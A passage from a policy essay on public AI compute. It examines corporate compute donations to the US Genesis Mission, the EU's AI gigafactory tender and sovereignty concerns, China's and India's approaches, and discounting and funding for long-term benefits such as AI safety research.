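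A government that rents computing power from cloud companies doesn't have to buy chips, but it strengthens the largest of those companies. Sitaraman and Parek add that the government can come to depend on them. A government that never runs its own systems may also lose the knowledge it needs to write a good contract.

### Donated compute

The US pilot began with about $30 million in federal money and $80 million in private contributions, so companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the total. Amazon's cloud business gave computing time, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. Most such gifts are compute credits, which recipients cannot exchange for cash or spend on anything else. Donating credits costs a company less than their list price, because that price includes its profit. The company also gains users who learn its tools and may later pay for them.

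Donations now play a much larger part in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) listed 24 organisations that signed agreements with the Department of Energy that December, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. PYMNTS described the department's list of collaborators as "effectively enshrining" the current cloud and chip giants. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million but did not break the figure down by company.

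On 8 October, the administration announced a larger sum, $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from eleven companies. The announcement came in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), a White House fact sheet for a science summit in Washington. The news site The Vanguard USA listed every pledge, and some companies or news reports gave further terms.

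| Company | Pledge | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Over five years; covers universities, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government |
| AMD | $500 million | |
| OpenAI | $200 million | |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Over three years; access to its Claude models, credits and training |
| Google | $150 million | |
| AMP | $100 million | |
| Emerald AI | $100 million | |
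| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | Up to this amount over three years, as credits on existing contracts |
| Armada | $50 million | |
| Crusoe | $50 million | |
| Micron | $50 million | |

Anthropic's terms come from CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*, and Amazon's come from MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The fact sheet gives no delivery period, no division of the credits among agencies and no method for valuing them, as The Vanguard USA noted. Outsiders also can't tell how much the $2.4 billion overlaps with the $800 million announced in July.

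These gaps make it very hard to estimate how much computing the gift will provide. If the whole sum were spent on H100 time at $2.74 an hour, it would run about 100,000 chips for one year, or 20,000 for five. At the median advertised price, it would run only about 78,000 for a year. The actual amount must be smaller, since part of the total is software and part of Nvidia's pledge is investment in quantum computing. Nvidia has not published an itemised breakdown.

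Scientists may also struggle to get time on the machines. Cloud companies already face high demand and can charge high prices, and it is unclear how they will reserve capacity for research, according to *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Without firm terms, a company donating computing time has an incentive to offer scientists whatever it cannot sell, such as older chips or off-peak hours.

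Companies can also use free access to win paying customers later. Anthropic earlier offered federal agencies its Claude models for $1 per user, an offer due to expire at the end of October 2026. Under a new agreement, described in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, agencies pay for what they use, at a 40 per cent discount and with no minimum spend. That price may be fair, but agencies that have built their work around a tool at $1 per user are in a weaker position to refuse the next offer. Laboratories that build their work around donated credits will face the same problem when the credits run out.

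Companies influence the Genesis Mission through the grants it awards as well as through their own gifts. Large teams applying to one $293 million funding round had to include a private partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Among the participants in the first 278 awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits. Research groups will find it harder to turn down corporate partners if their other income shrinks. Federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027, even though the administration has committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission's scientific challenges (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

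At the October summit, President Trump gave the National Medal of Science to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su and Alphabet's Sergey Brin, whose companies had pledged $1.65 billion of the total. This does not show that there was a bargain, but a scheme that relies on these companies' goodwill can hardly serve as a check on them.

### Keeping more of the value public

The usual reply is to attach conditions to public computing, such as Europe's rule that companies must publish their results in return for free time on its supercomputers. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend tying funding and renewal to regular reports on what a project has achieved, so that it can't keep its support just because it had a good label at the start. The market-failure argument requires separating projects that need public support from those that companies would fund themselves. Conditions on users help with this,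 because a firm that expects to profit from secrecy will decline the offer and pay for its own computing. These conditions will matter more if hyperscalers become customers of Europe's new facilities.

However, conditions on users do not affect suppliers. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not the scientists who use it publish their work. To win concessions from Nvidia, a government has to bargain over the purchase, where its position is weakest. Joint buying, as in EuroHPC, should help a little. Donors are even harder to hold to conditions, because a company can withdraw a gift if it dislikes the terms.

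Open licences prevent anyone from taking a publicly funded model private, whereas Meta's licence for Llama restricts some uses and allows the company to revoke permission. But large companies can use open models too, and they have more machines to run them on. Tan and colleagues expect Meta and similar firms to gain if public money makes open models cheaper to run, because more of the value then goes to whoever sells the applications. They use this to argue that companies should support public AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that openness alone would weaken the large companies.

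Buying from several suppliers addresses the chip problem more directly. According to insideHPC, products made for the Genesis Mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should run on different makers' chips. If the Department of Energy enforces this, researchers will be able to switch suppliers when they get a better offer. Testing software on several kinds of chip takes skilled labour, so the rule may achieve little without money for engineers. AMD's $500 million pledge could help, because AMD, as Nvidia's smaller rival, has a strong incentive to make its chips easy for scientists to use. Britain has also bought AMD chips for public research.

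Competition policy could help customers that public machines have no room for. For example, a rule requiring cloud companies to treat customers alike would protect all of them. Tan and colleagues argue, however, that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. They are right that a rule will not produce a Swedish language model. But while public schemes remain so small, the case for regulation is stronger on prices. Sitaraman and Pascal want both regulation and public computing, partly because a government that runs its own machines would know what a fair price is.

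No public scheme has yet measurably reduced concentration in AI chips, cloud computing or general-purpose models. Existing schemes are probably too small to do so, and the US pilot had far too small a share of the world's chips to change what anyone else pays. LAION comes closest to an exception, since many people adopted its models as a free alternative. But the evidence is a count of downloads, and nobody has shown that any commercial developer lowered a price or lost a customer as a result. A larger scheme could test the argument by comparing how prices and terms change for eligible users and for similar ineligible users after it opens.

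## The argument from national independence and industrial policy

Governments outside the United States and China also worry that most of the companies that own computing power answer to a foreign state. A Portuguese ministry that rents machines from Microsoft depends on Microsoft's prices, American law and the US government's willingness to let the service continue. The remedy is usually called "compute sovereignty", meaning that a country can obtain and control the compute it needs without another country's permission. Ministers often add the industrial policy argument that having machines at home helps domestic companies grow. The European Union uses both arguments to justify its largest compute plan, a set of "AI gigafactories".

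### What foreign control can cost

Companies headquartered in the United States or China operate 95 per cent of the world's commercial AI compute, according to an estimate cited in *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025), a study for the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Customers in other countries have little influence over these companies' prices, and regulators in those countries have less power over foreign suppliers than over domestic ones.

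Foreign law is a separate problem. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Data that a Frankfurt hospital keeps in an American cloud company's German data centre is therefore within reach of an American court.

A foreign government can also stop the supply, as the United States did when it barred sales of its best AI chips to China in 2022. Allies may also be at risk. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) note that the EU accepted its recent trade deal with Washington under the threat that America would stop supporting Ukraine's defence. They judge that a sudden loss of Nvidia's chips or American cloud services would "cripple Europe".

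The industrial argument is that public investment in computing will promote growth. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories, predicts that regions able to develop advanced AI models at scale will lead in innovation and attract the best scientists. The European Commission adds that steady, large orders for computing will encourage European companies to design AI chips and eventually make them. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the scheme as a way to keep businesses and researchers from depending only on foreign providers.

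This is a version of the infant-industry argument. A new European cloud company has high costs because it has few customers, and it has few customers because high costs push up its prices. A large public order could give it enough business to lower its costs and prices. But governments can use the same reasoning to justify endless support for a company that will never compete, so it becomes clear whether the support worked when the public order ends.

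### Location, operator, software and chips

A country can control some parts of a computing service but not others, and each part exposes it to a different kind of foreign pressure. The EU's rules for the gigafactories are much stricter about some parts than others.

| Part of the service | What a foreign power could do if it controlled this part | Rule for the gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Seize the machines or close the site | The site must be in an EU country, and the data from its core operations must stay in the EU |
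| Operator | Order the company to hand over data or drop a customer | Europeans must control the lead company, and critical operations must take place in the EU |
| Software | Withdraw a licence, raise fees or stop updates | Bidders must plan for European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year of operation |
| Chips | Block new chips and spare parts | Bidders may propose European chips |

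A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, but a ban on chip exports takes years to have its full effect, because installed machines keep running until they fail or become too old to compete. A government that fears a sudden cutoff should therefore first address who operates its computers, while domestically made chips matter most in a long dispute.

Building data centres in a country does little by itself for national independence. The Japanese investment group SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion of AI data centres in France, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA*, but these would be foreign-owned.

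Kyosovska and Renda discuss a harder case, an agreement between OpenAI and the German software company SAP. A German operator, Delos Cloud, would run the service in Germany under German government control. That should protect the data and day-to-day operations, but it is less clear whether the service could keep working if OpenAI withdrew. SAP replies that sovereignty means owning the rules, the operations and the data, and does not require a country to reinvent every layer. Kyosovska and Renda support that view by saying that nobody thinks a marathon winner less French for running in foreign shoes, but this analogy holds only while the foreign supplier keeps selling.

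### From AI Factories to gigafactories

Europe's first response was the AI Factories. EuroHPC, Europe's joint buyer of supercomputers, now oversees 19 of them, and 13 "antennas" give users in other countries remote access. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful site, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, while Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI was planned with at least 2,100 accelerators.

Kyosovska and Renda compared the locations of the first 13 factories with data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most of the sites are far from Europe's main centres of AI research and business. Distance need not stop researchers from using a supercomputer, because they can do so remotely, but it is a bigger problem for the claim that a factory will create a cluster of local companies.

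The preamble to the regulation that the Council adopted in January 2026 acknowledges that even the best AI Factories can develop mainly "middle-range" models. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI Factory. The regulation also changes who pays. Public money funds the AI Factories' supercomputers, whereas private consortia will build the gigafactories and run them as businesses.

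EuroHPC opened the competition for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It invited bids for up to seven sites, which it expects to attract more than €20 billion of private money (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The public contribution is up to €10 billion, half from the EU and half from member states, 18 of which have signed the joint purchasing agreement (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the sites into two groups, or "lots".

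| | Lot 1: up to four medium sites | Lot 2: up to three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU pays | At least as much as the EU pays |

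At these minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. That is about 25 times as much compute as JUPITER has, but only about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The EU will give its share of the machine time free to public bodies, to companies doing research under EU programmes, and to small and growing firms for their own innovation. It may also give free time to projects that win a competition to build advanced open models. Each site will have a public governance body, and the operator will need its approval for a change of ownership or for any sensitive agreement with foreign users.

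### How the advance purchase works

The regulation let EuroHPC either pay for part of the machines or promise to buy time on them, and EuroHPC chose to buy time. The consortium raises all the money, builds the site within 18 months of signing, and must pass a technical audit before the site opens. EuroHPC and the participating states then pay in instalments for five years, at prices the consortium set in its bid.

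The EU's share cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, and one or more states must at least match it. For €2 billion of machines, the EU could promise to buy up to €340 million of compute. If it promised the full amount, the consortium would have at least €680 million of guaranteed sales, or €136 million a year.

The consortium can borrow against this promise. At 5 per cent interest, five yearly payments of €136 million would repay a loan of about €590 million, enough to buy nearly 30 per cent of the machines. In practice a bank would lend less, because the consortium also needs some of the income to run the site.

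A promise to buy is worth much less to a builder than a grant of the same size. A consortium with a €680 million grant could spend it on chips and still sell all of the chips' computing time. Under the advance purchase it must supply €680 million of services in return, so it benefits mainly from guaranteed income and the cheaper borrowing that follows. Taxpayers are better off with the advance purchase if the project fails, because they pay nothing for a site that never opens, but they bear the risk of falling prices. EuroHPC requires that prices in the second phase, adjusted for chip performance, stay at or below the original level, but the consortium does not have to lower them if market prices fall.

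The fixed sums in the table reduce the guarantee further. In the first phase, EU and matching national money would guarantee €400 million of sales for a large site and €200 million for a medium one. If a site spent €2 billion on machines, that would equal 20 or 10 per cent of the spending, well below the 34 per cent that the two caps imply. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on machines to qualify for the EU's full €1 billion, yet EuroHPC's indicative cost for an entire gigafactory starts at €4–5 billion.

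The EU has committed only €1 billion across all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs governments' agreement. Bidders must still submit a binding plan for reaching full size. Industry experts see this uncertainty as one of the scheme's main problems, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by the news site Reporter. Banks will lend little against income that depends on a future budget vote. The percentage also excludes buildings, staff and electricity.

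### Repeated delays

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and by June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. It planned to open the competition in the first quarter of 2026, then moved the date to May. EuroHPC opened it at the end of July.

Bids for the gigafactories were due by 12 November. On 22 October, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported, citing sources who spoke to the Spanish news agency Europa Press, that nobody had bid yet and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of failure, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

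A notice of 5 November on EuroHPC JU's competition page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), then moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures, but kept 3 December for large sites. Anyone who had already started or submitted a bid had to enter it again. El Derecho, a Spanish legal news site, has since reported a further extension for large sites, to 30 December.

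Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the November delay "very regrettable", according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*. She said member states had asked for time to organise money and contracts, and hoped projects could start within a year. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid, said in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. Clubic quotes Maria Nowicka, a researcher at interface, as saying she had lost count of the postponements.

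Delay is especially damaging because the machines lose value quickly. A consortium that planned its finances around one generation of chips may have to start again when the next arrives. Several companies have gone ahead without the EU. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building its own data centre south of Berlin.

### Who would use the machines

A gigafactory's public customers would use only a small part of it. At €2.40 per GPU-hour, roughly the market price of an H100 in October 2026, the first-phase €400 million for a large site would buy about 167 million GPU-hours over five years. The site's first 40,000 chips could supply about 1.75 billion. Public buyers would take about a tenth of the capacity, or less if they paid more for extra services, and the consortium would have to sell the rest.

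Hess and Sieker doubt that Europe has the customers for a gigafactory. In the United States, a leading AI laboratory often fills a very large site by itself. By October 2025 they counted 36 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a common threshold for the largest models. American laboratories had built 28 of them, and Mistral of France, the only European developer on the list, had built two. Hess and Sieker therefore considered it highly improbable that a European gigafactory could rely on a single leading laboratory as its customer.

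Mistral is also building a data centre for itself near Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips, and borrowed nearly €1 billion for it in March 2026. During discussions of the French bid, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the EU programme's national approach "completely stupid" and said that anything successful in this field had to work on a European scale, according to Clubic. The funding rules help explain his complaint. A state that wants a site must promise money for one on its own territory, and EuroHPC expects sites in at least seven countries.

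The large companies that might build the sites have doubts too. Deutsche Telekom's head, Tim Höttges, has made its participation conditional on guaranteed demand from industry and government. Telefónica is considering a stake of only 10 to 15 per cent in a Spanish joint venture. Three participants in the application process told Reporter that early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model, and industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Bidders have a reason to sound gloomy, because they would gain from a more generous guarantee. Mistral's decision to borrow for its own machines is better evidence, because the company is spending money on it.

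Ordinary businesses are a possible alternative, but few were using AI when the EU designed the scheme. Kyosovska and Renda report that 13.5 per cent of European companies used it in 2024, against a target of 75 per cent by 2030. Hess and Sieker list talent as well as compute among the causes of Europe's shortage of large models, noting that 57 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States and 16 per cent in Britain, France and Germany combined.

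Hess and Sieker would prefer sites that combine many small and medium-sized customers and compete with private clouds through training, ready-made software and technical support. The tender goes some way in that direction, because EuroHPC is buying managed services instead of bare chips. For medium sites, half of the public purchase is for platforms on which researchers build and train models, and half is for finished AI services that a small company or town hall could use without its own experts. Industry experts complained to Reporter that the even split did not match the market, where they estimated that 70 per cent of demand is for running models. The complaint seems overstated, because the split applies only to the public purchase and the development platforms can run models too.

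The Commission answers that Europe's needs are different from America's. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* that the plan was "not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute", because European industry wants its data under European law and out of reach of other countries. Virkkunen points to the interest from bidders, saying the Commission had expected four or five projects and received 77. But those were proposals to build sites, which are weak evidence of how many people want to rent time on them.

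The Czech bidder has agreements with two customers, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to use tens of megawatts of capacity. A medium site must eventually be able to power 120 megawatts of equipment, so these two could fill a useful part of it. However, Multiverse also belongs to the Spanish consortium. If both bids include its demand, adding them up overstates the number of customers in Europe.

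### Hyperscalers as anchor customers

One way to fill the remaining space is to rent it to American cloud companies. EuroHPC explicitly allows large cloud companies to become anchor customers, the early clients whose large contracts make a project viable. They could control the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and those services would not have to meet the site's general sovereignty conditions.

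Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by Zuzanna Warso for a European digital-policy think tank, argues that the gigafactories could reproduce the dependence they were meant to reduce. The European Commission forecasts that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 per cent of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. American investors already finance much of the expansion, so the gigafactories could rely on foreign funding as well as foreign customers. The essay *The AI Gigafactory* finds a similar problem even in plans that pool demand from European laboratories and start-ups, because the EU would still be subsidising the computing costs of companies it wants to rely on less.

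EuroHPC's safeguards are real but limited. The site must screen all end users, including a hyperscaler's customers. Europeans must keep control of the building and the core systems, and bidders need a plan, with dates, for attracting a wider range of European customers. A European operator that earns steady rent from Microsoft is also in a stronger position than one with empty data halls.

The danger comes after five years, when public payments end. If the hyperscaler's lease runs longer, the operator will then depend on that one customer to repay its loans. A fixed limit on the share that any foreign company may rent would be easier to enforce than a plan. The tender also gives public users weak protection in a shortage. If they need one undivided block of machines for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, the consortium has to provide it only on a "best-efforts basis".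 A government that wanted the site as insurance against a foreign cut-off would need a firmer right to take it over in an emergency.

### American chips in European buildings

Every gigafactory bid that Clubic knew of in June 2026 planned to use only Nvidia chips, and no consortium had formally included European ones. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy* draws on the CEPS study to describe how Europe buys more from Nvidia as it builds more computing power. Eighteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how this would reduce dependence. According to Techzine, Regnier did not answer directly.

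The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders obtain hardware. This widens the choice of supplier, but all three companies are American, so one export order from Washington could stop all three from supplying it. The regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate joint contracts for scarce parts such as advanced processors, which could lower the price.

Kyosovska and Renda accept that Europe has almost no alternative to American chips for now. Chinese chips might provoke American retaliation, and an all-European design would make the sites uncompetitive. They propose buying American chips while gradually building European ones, on conditions that would let Europe switch later. They want publicly funded sites to run open-source software, mix chips from several makers, and press Nvidia to open CUDA, the software that ties programs to its chips. Some AI Factories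 already show that a mixture is possible. LUMI in Finland, for example, runs on AMD hardware.

Gigafactories seem unlikely to create a European chip industry within the life of the scheme. The European Court of Auditors expects the EU's share of world semiconductor production to rise only from 9.8 to 11.7 per cent by 2030. Since consortia must offer competitive prices, few will choose an unproven chip unless somebody covers the extra cost. Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, argues that Europe should support computing and give up the idea of a "semiconductor fortress".

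Hess and Sieker conclude that no fully sovereign AI computing supply chain exists anywhere. American companies design most GPUs, and a Taiwanese company makes them, using machines it depends on from Japan, the United States and the Netherlands. Europe relies on foreign chips but has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography equipment that chip factories need. A country that cut off Europe would have to consider what it might lose in return.

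The Commission also replies that gigafactories are only one of its measures. Virkkunen (2026) told Parliament in March that a Cloud and AI Development Act would aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030. The act would also define a "sovereign" cloud service and set criteria for public bodies that buy one. These rules could help European operators more than the gigafactories would, because public bodies would remain customers after the five-year purchase ended.

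### China and India

China has gone furthest towards controlling every part of its computing supply, partly because American export rules left it little choice. Its national computing network links data centres around eight regional hubs and is meant to send work from the crowded east to western provinces that have more land and energy. The state has also pushed companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Huawei makes up for weaker processors by linking larger numbers of them together, as Kyosovska and Renda describe. This approach protects China against a foreign supplier but leaves its AI companies with scarcer and less efficient hardware. European companies can still buy the best American chips, so they would lose much more under a similar policy.

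India has accepted less control in exchange for faster access. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Companies, most of them Indian, own and run the machines, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The pool includes cheaper chips than the H100, so its price is not directly comparable with the $2.74 market rate.

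India therefore controls where its computing power is located and mostly controls the operators, but the chips are still largely American. Europe would get about the same control from its gigafactories in their first years. India assembled its pool in under two years because it rented from existing data centres. The EU wants much larger sites and has to wait for them to be built. Twenty-two months after von der Leyen's announcement, it has not yet chosen any consortium.

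## The argument from long-term public benefit

A company that builds a gigafactory must recover its money within a few years, before newer chips make its machines obsolete. A government can consider benefits that arrive much later. Some supporters of public compute therefore want the state to pay for computing whose results may matter most in 20 or 50 years, such as research on fusion power, rare diseases and the safety of AI.

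Private investors will wait for some distant returns if they can own them. Pension funds, for example, buy forests and toll roads that will earn money for decades, because they will own the timber and the tolls. Hardly anyone can own a piece of knowledge for that long, since a patent normally lasts 20 years. This limit matters less to a state, because it taxes the whole economy, including companies that profit from a discovery long after the patent has expired. A state is also responsible for citizens who are still children. The argument for public investment is therefore strongest where benefits are both distant and hard to own.

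### Discounting and the break-even point

Economists compare benefits in different years by discounting them, counting a future pound as worth less than a pound today. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, £103.50 next year counts the same as £100 now. A benefit of £1 million in 50 years' time counts as £179,000 today at 3.5 per cent, £34,000 at 7 per cent, and about £900 at 15 per cent, a rate that an investor in start-ups might demand.

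The British Treasury has long discounted the future benefits of public projects at 3.5 per cent a year. Of that, 1.5 points allow for impatience and for the risk of a disaster that wipes out the benefits. The other 2 points reflect expected growth in incomes, because an extra pound means less to richer people. American officials have often used 7 per cent, an estimate of what the same money would earn in private business. If AI made incomes grow much faster than 2 per cent a year, the Treasury's method would give a higher rate, which would weaken the case for paying now for distant benefits.

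A public machine that costs £100 million, including electricity and staff, breaks even when its discounted benefits add up to £100 million. If the benefits are the same every year for *n* years and the discount rate is *r*, it needs a yearly benefit of £100 million × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

| When the benefits arrive | Needed each year at 3.5% | Needed each year at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| For 5 years | £22.1m | £24.4m |
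| For 10 years | £12.0m | £14.2m |
| For 50 years | £4.3m | £7.2m |
| For 50 years, after a ten-year wait | £6.0m | £14.3m |

If the benefits end when the chips wear out, the machine must produce benefits of more than £20 million a year, and the discount rate makes little difference. If they last 50 years, £4.3 million a year is enough at the lower rate. The wait in the last row is realistic, because Fieldhouse and Mertens found that most of the productivity gain from public research took eight to fifteen years to appear. At 7 per cent, a ten-year wait cancels the whole advantage of longer-lasting benefits.

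Estimates of a scheme's long-term benefit should count only benefits that would not have happened without it. Suppose a public machine leads to a discovery worth £10 million a year, but another laboratory would have made the same discovery five years later. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the machine's contribution is the first five years of benefits, worth about £45 million, and not the full 50 years, worth about £235 million. Counting all 50 years assumes that nobody else would have made the discovery in that time.

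A low discount rate also gives more weight to lasting costs. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, warn that society can meet the energy demand from AI's growth only at significant cost to present and future generations. Public machines can reduce this cost but not eliminate it. Britain's Isambard-AI uses renewable electricity, and cooling adds only about 6 per cent to its power use, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

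### How compute could produce lasting benefits

Any benefit that outlasts the chips has to come from what people learned or built with them, most obviously published data and methods. Tan and colleagues credit open models trained on public supercomputers, such as LAION's, with starting a wave of open work, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and several large training datasets. Better models replace these models within a year or two, so a 50-year benefit is more plausible for a scientific result, such as the structure of a protein.

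Public compute can also go to problems that offer companies too little revenue. If a treatment costs £50 million to develop and only 1,000 people have the disease, the developer must earn £50,000 per patient to break even. Researchers funded by the British Heart Foundation are using Isambard-AI to model proteins linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Others are mapping air pollution across the whole country at a resolution of one square metre, or training language models that include Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. Nightingale-AI, listed in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *IS26 long programme*, aims to build open medical models from scans, genetic data and doctors' notes.

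The UK government steers some of this work by choosing subjects in advance. Its *AI open access call*, which closed in September 2026, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for subjects such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medical research. Renting 1.4 million GPU-hours would cost roughly £3 million at October 2026 prices. Isambard-AI fully opened in August 2025, too recently for any of its medical projects to have produced a treatment.

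Skilled people and stable organisations may last longer than the machines. The Bristol centre's engineers help users adapt their programs to its computer, and those users can take the skill elsewhere. In the United States, the National Science Foundation is setting up a permanent operations centre for the National AI Research Resource. The supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas that will run it have decades of experience and have operated through many generations of hardware. This benefit is hard to value, partly because trained staff can leave for better-paid jobs in industry. If they do, the country keeps their skills, but the public institution has to train new staff.

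### Why companies may underfund AI safety

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or a loss of human control. It is a good test of the long-term argument because its main benefit, avoiding a disaster, may be decades away and impossible to sell. A company that pays for a safety discovery also helps its rivals, and most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who are not its customers. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, but they are most likely to neglect dangers that do not yet affect sales.

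Safety researchers also compete for chips inside the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that initially spends 50 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, 45 per cent on customers and 5 per cent on safety. Safety findings reduce every later risk, so early work protects more than late work. In the scenario, 18 months pass between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts. Shifting compute from customers to safety, mostly near the beginning, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a more optimistic version. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. These figures illustrate the trade-off, but they follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts.

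In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured to a four-year effort to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. A group of scientists led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Public compute could support safety research without a company losing customers or slowing down, but the machines take a long time to build. Isambard-AI took a little under two years from concept to operation, which was fast for a public supercomputer. If a government ordered a similar machine at the start of Gan's 18 months, it would arrive after the period when it was most useful. A state that wants to help in such an emergency needs to have the machines beforehand, along with a rule for switching them to safety work.

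Outside researchers may also need compute to study how training affects a model's safety. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make important safety decisions when they choose and filter training data, long before they release a model. Academics can test and adjust a finished model, but they cannot easily find out how different training would have changed it. That takes many training runs, which few universities can afford.

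### What public schemes have provided for safety

Britain has linked its public computing power to AI safety more explicitly than most countries. In November 2023, while hosting an international AI safety summit, it tripled the budget of its AI Research Resource to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* gave safety research as a main reason and promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a state research team, priority access to the resource. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

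The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) repeated the promise of priority access and said the institute would focus on research that universities and companies could not or did not pursue. Neither document specified a number of GPU-hours or a share of the machine. A firm share would make it possible to check whether the promise was kept when other users wanted the same chips.

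AI safety has featured less consistently in the competitions open to other researchers. UKRI, the national research funder, named it as a suitable topic in its 2025 request for pilot projects, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* in June 2025 gave priority to fundamental AI research, biology, materials and defence. The call that closed in September 2026 named scientific subjects but not AI safety. Safety researchers could still have applied under a broader heading, and one project on Isambard-AI studies how easily attackers can corrupt AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

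The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government said applicants could receive grants of up to £1 million each, and that Amazon's cloud business would give the scheme up to £5 million in computing credits. At roughly £2 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy about 2.5 million GPU-hours, less than two of the largest awards in the 2026 science competition.

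*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, for a total of £27 million. One Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and will need to run it at a meaningful scale. Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, which probably takes little computing. Compute therefore limits some safety projects much more than others. The institute's figures count applications and awards, and it is too early to judge the findings.

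The American evidence is thinner. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, but not how many concerned safety or security, or how many GPU-hours those projects used. The National Deep Inference Fabric, described earlier, lets researchers study the internal workings of models, which is one branch of safety research. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot has directed much compute towards safety.

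Industry funds some outside work too. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists created in late 2023, has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI added £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. These gifts weaken the claim that companies won't fund any outside work, but they are tiny compared with what the same companies spend on chips.

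### Speeding up protective technology

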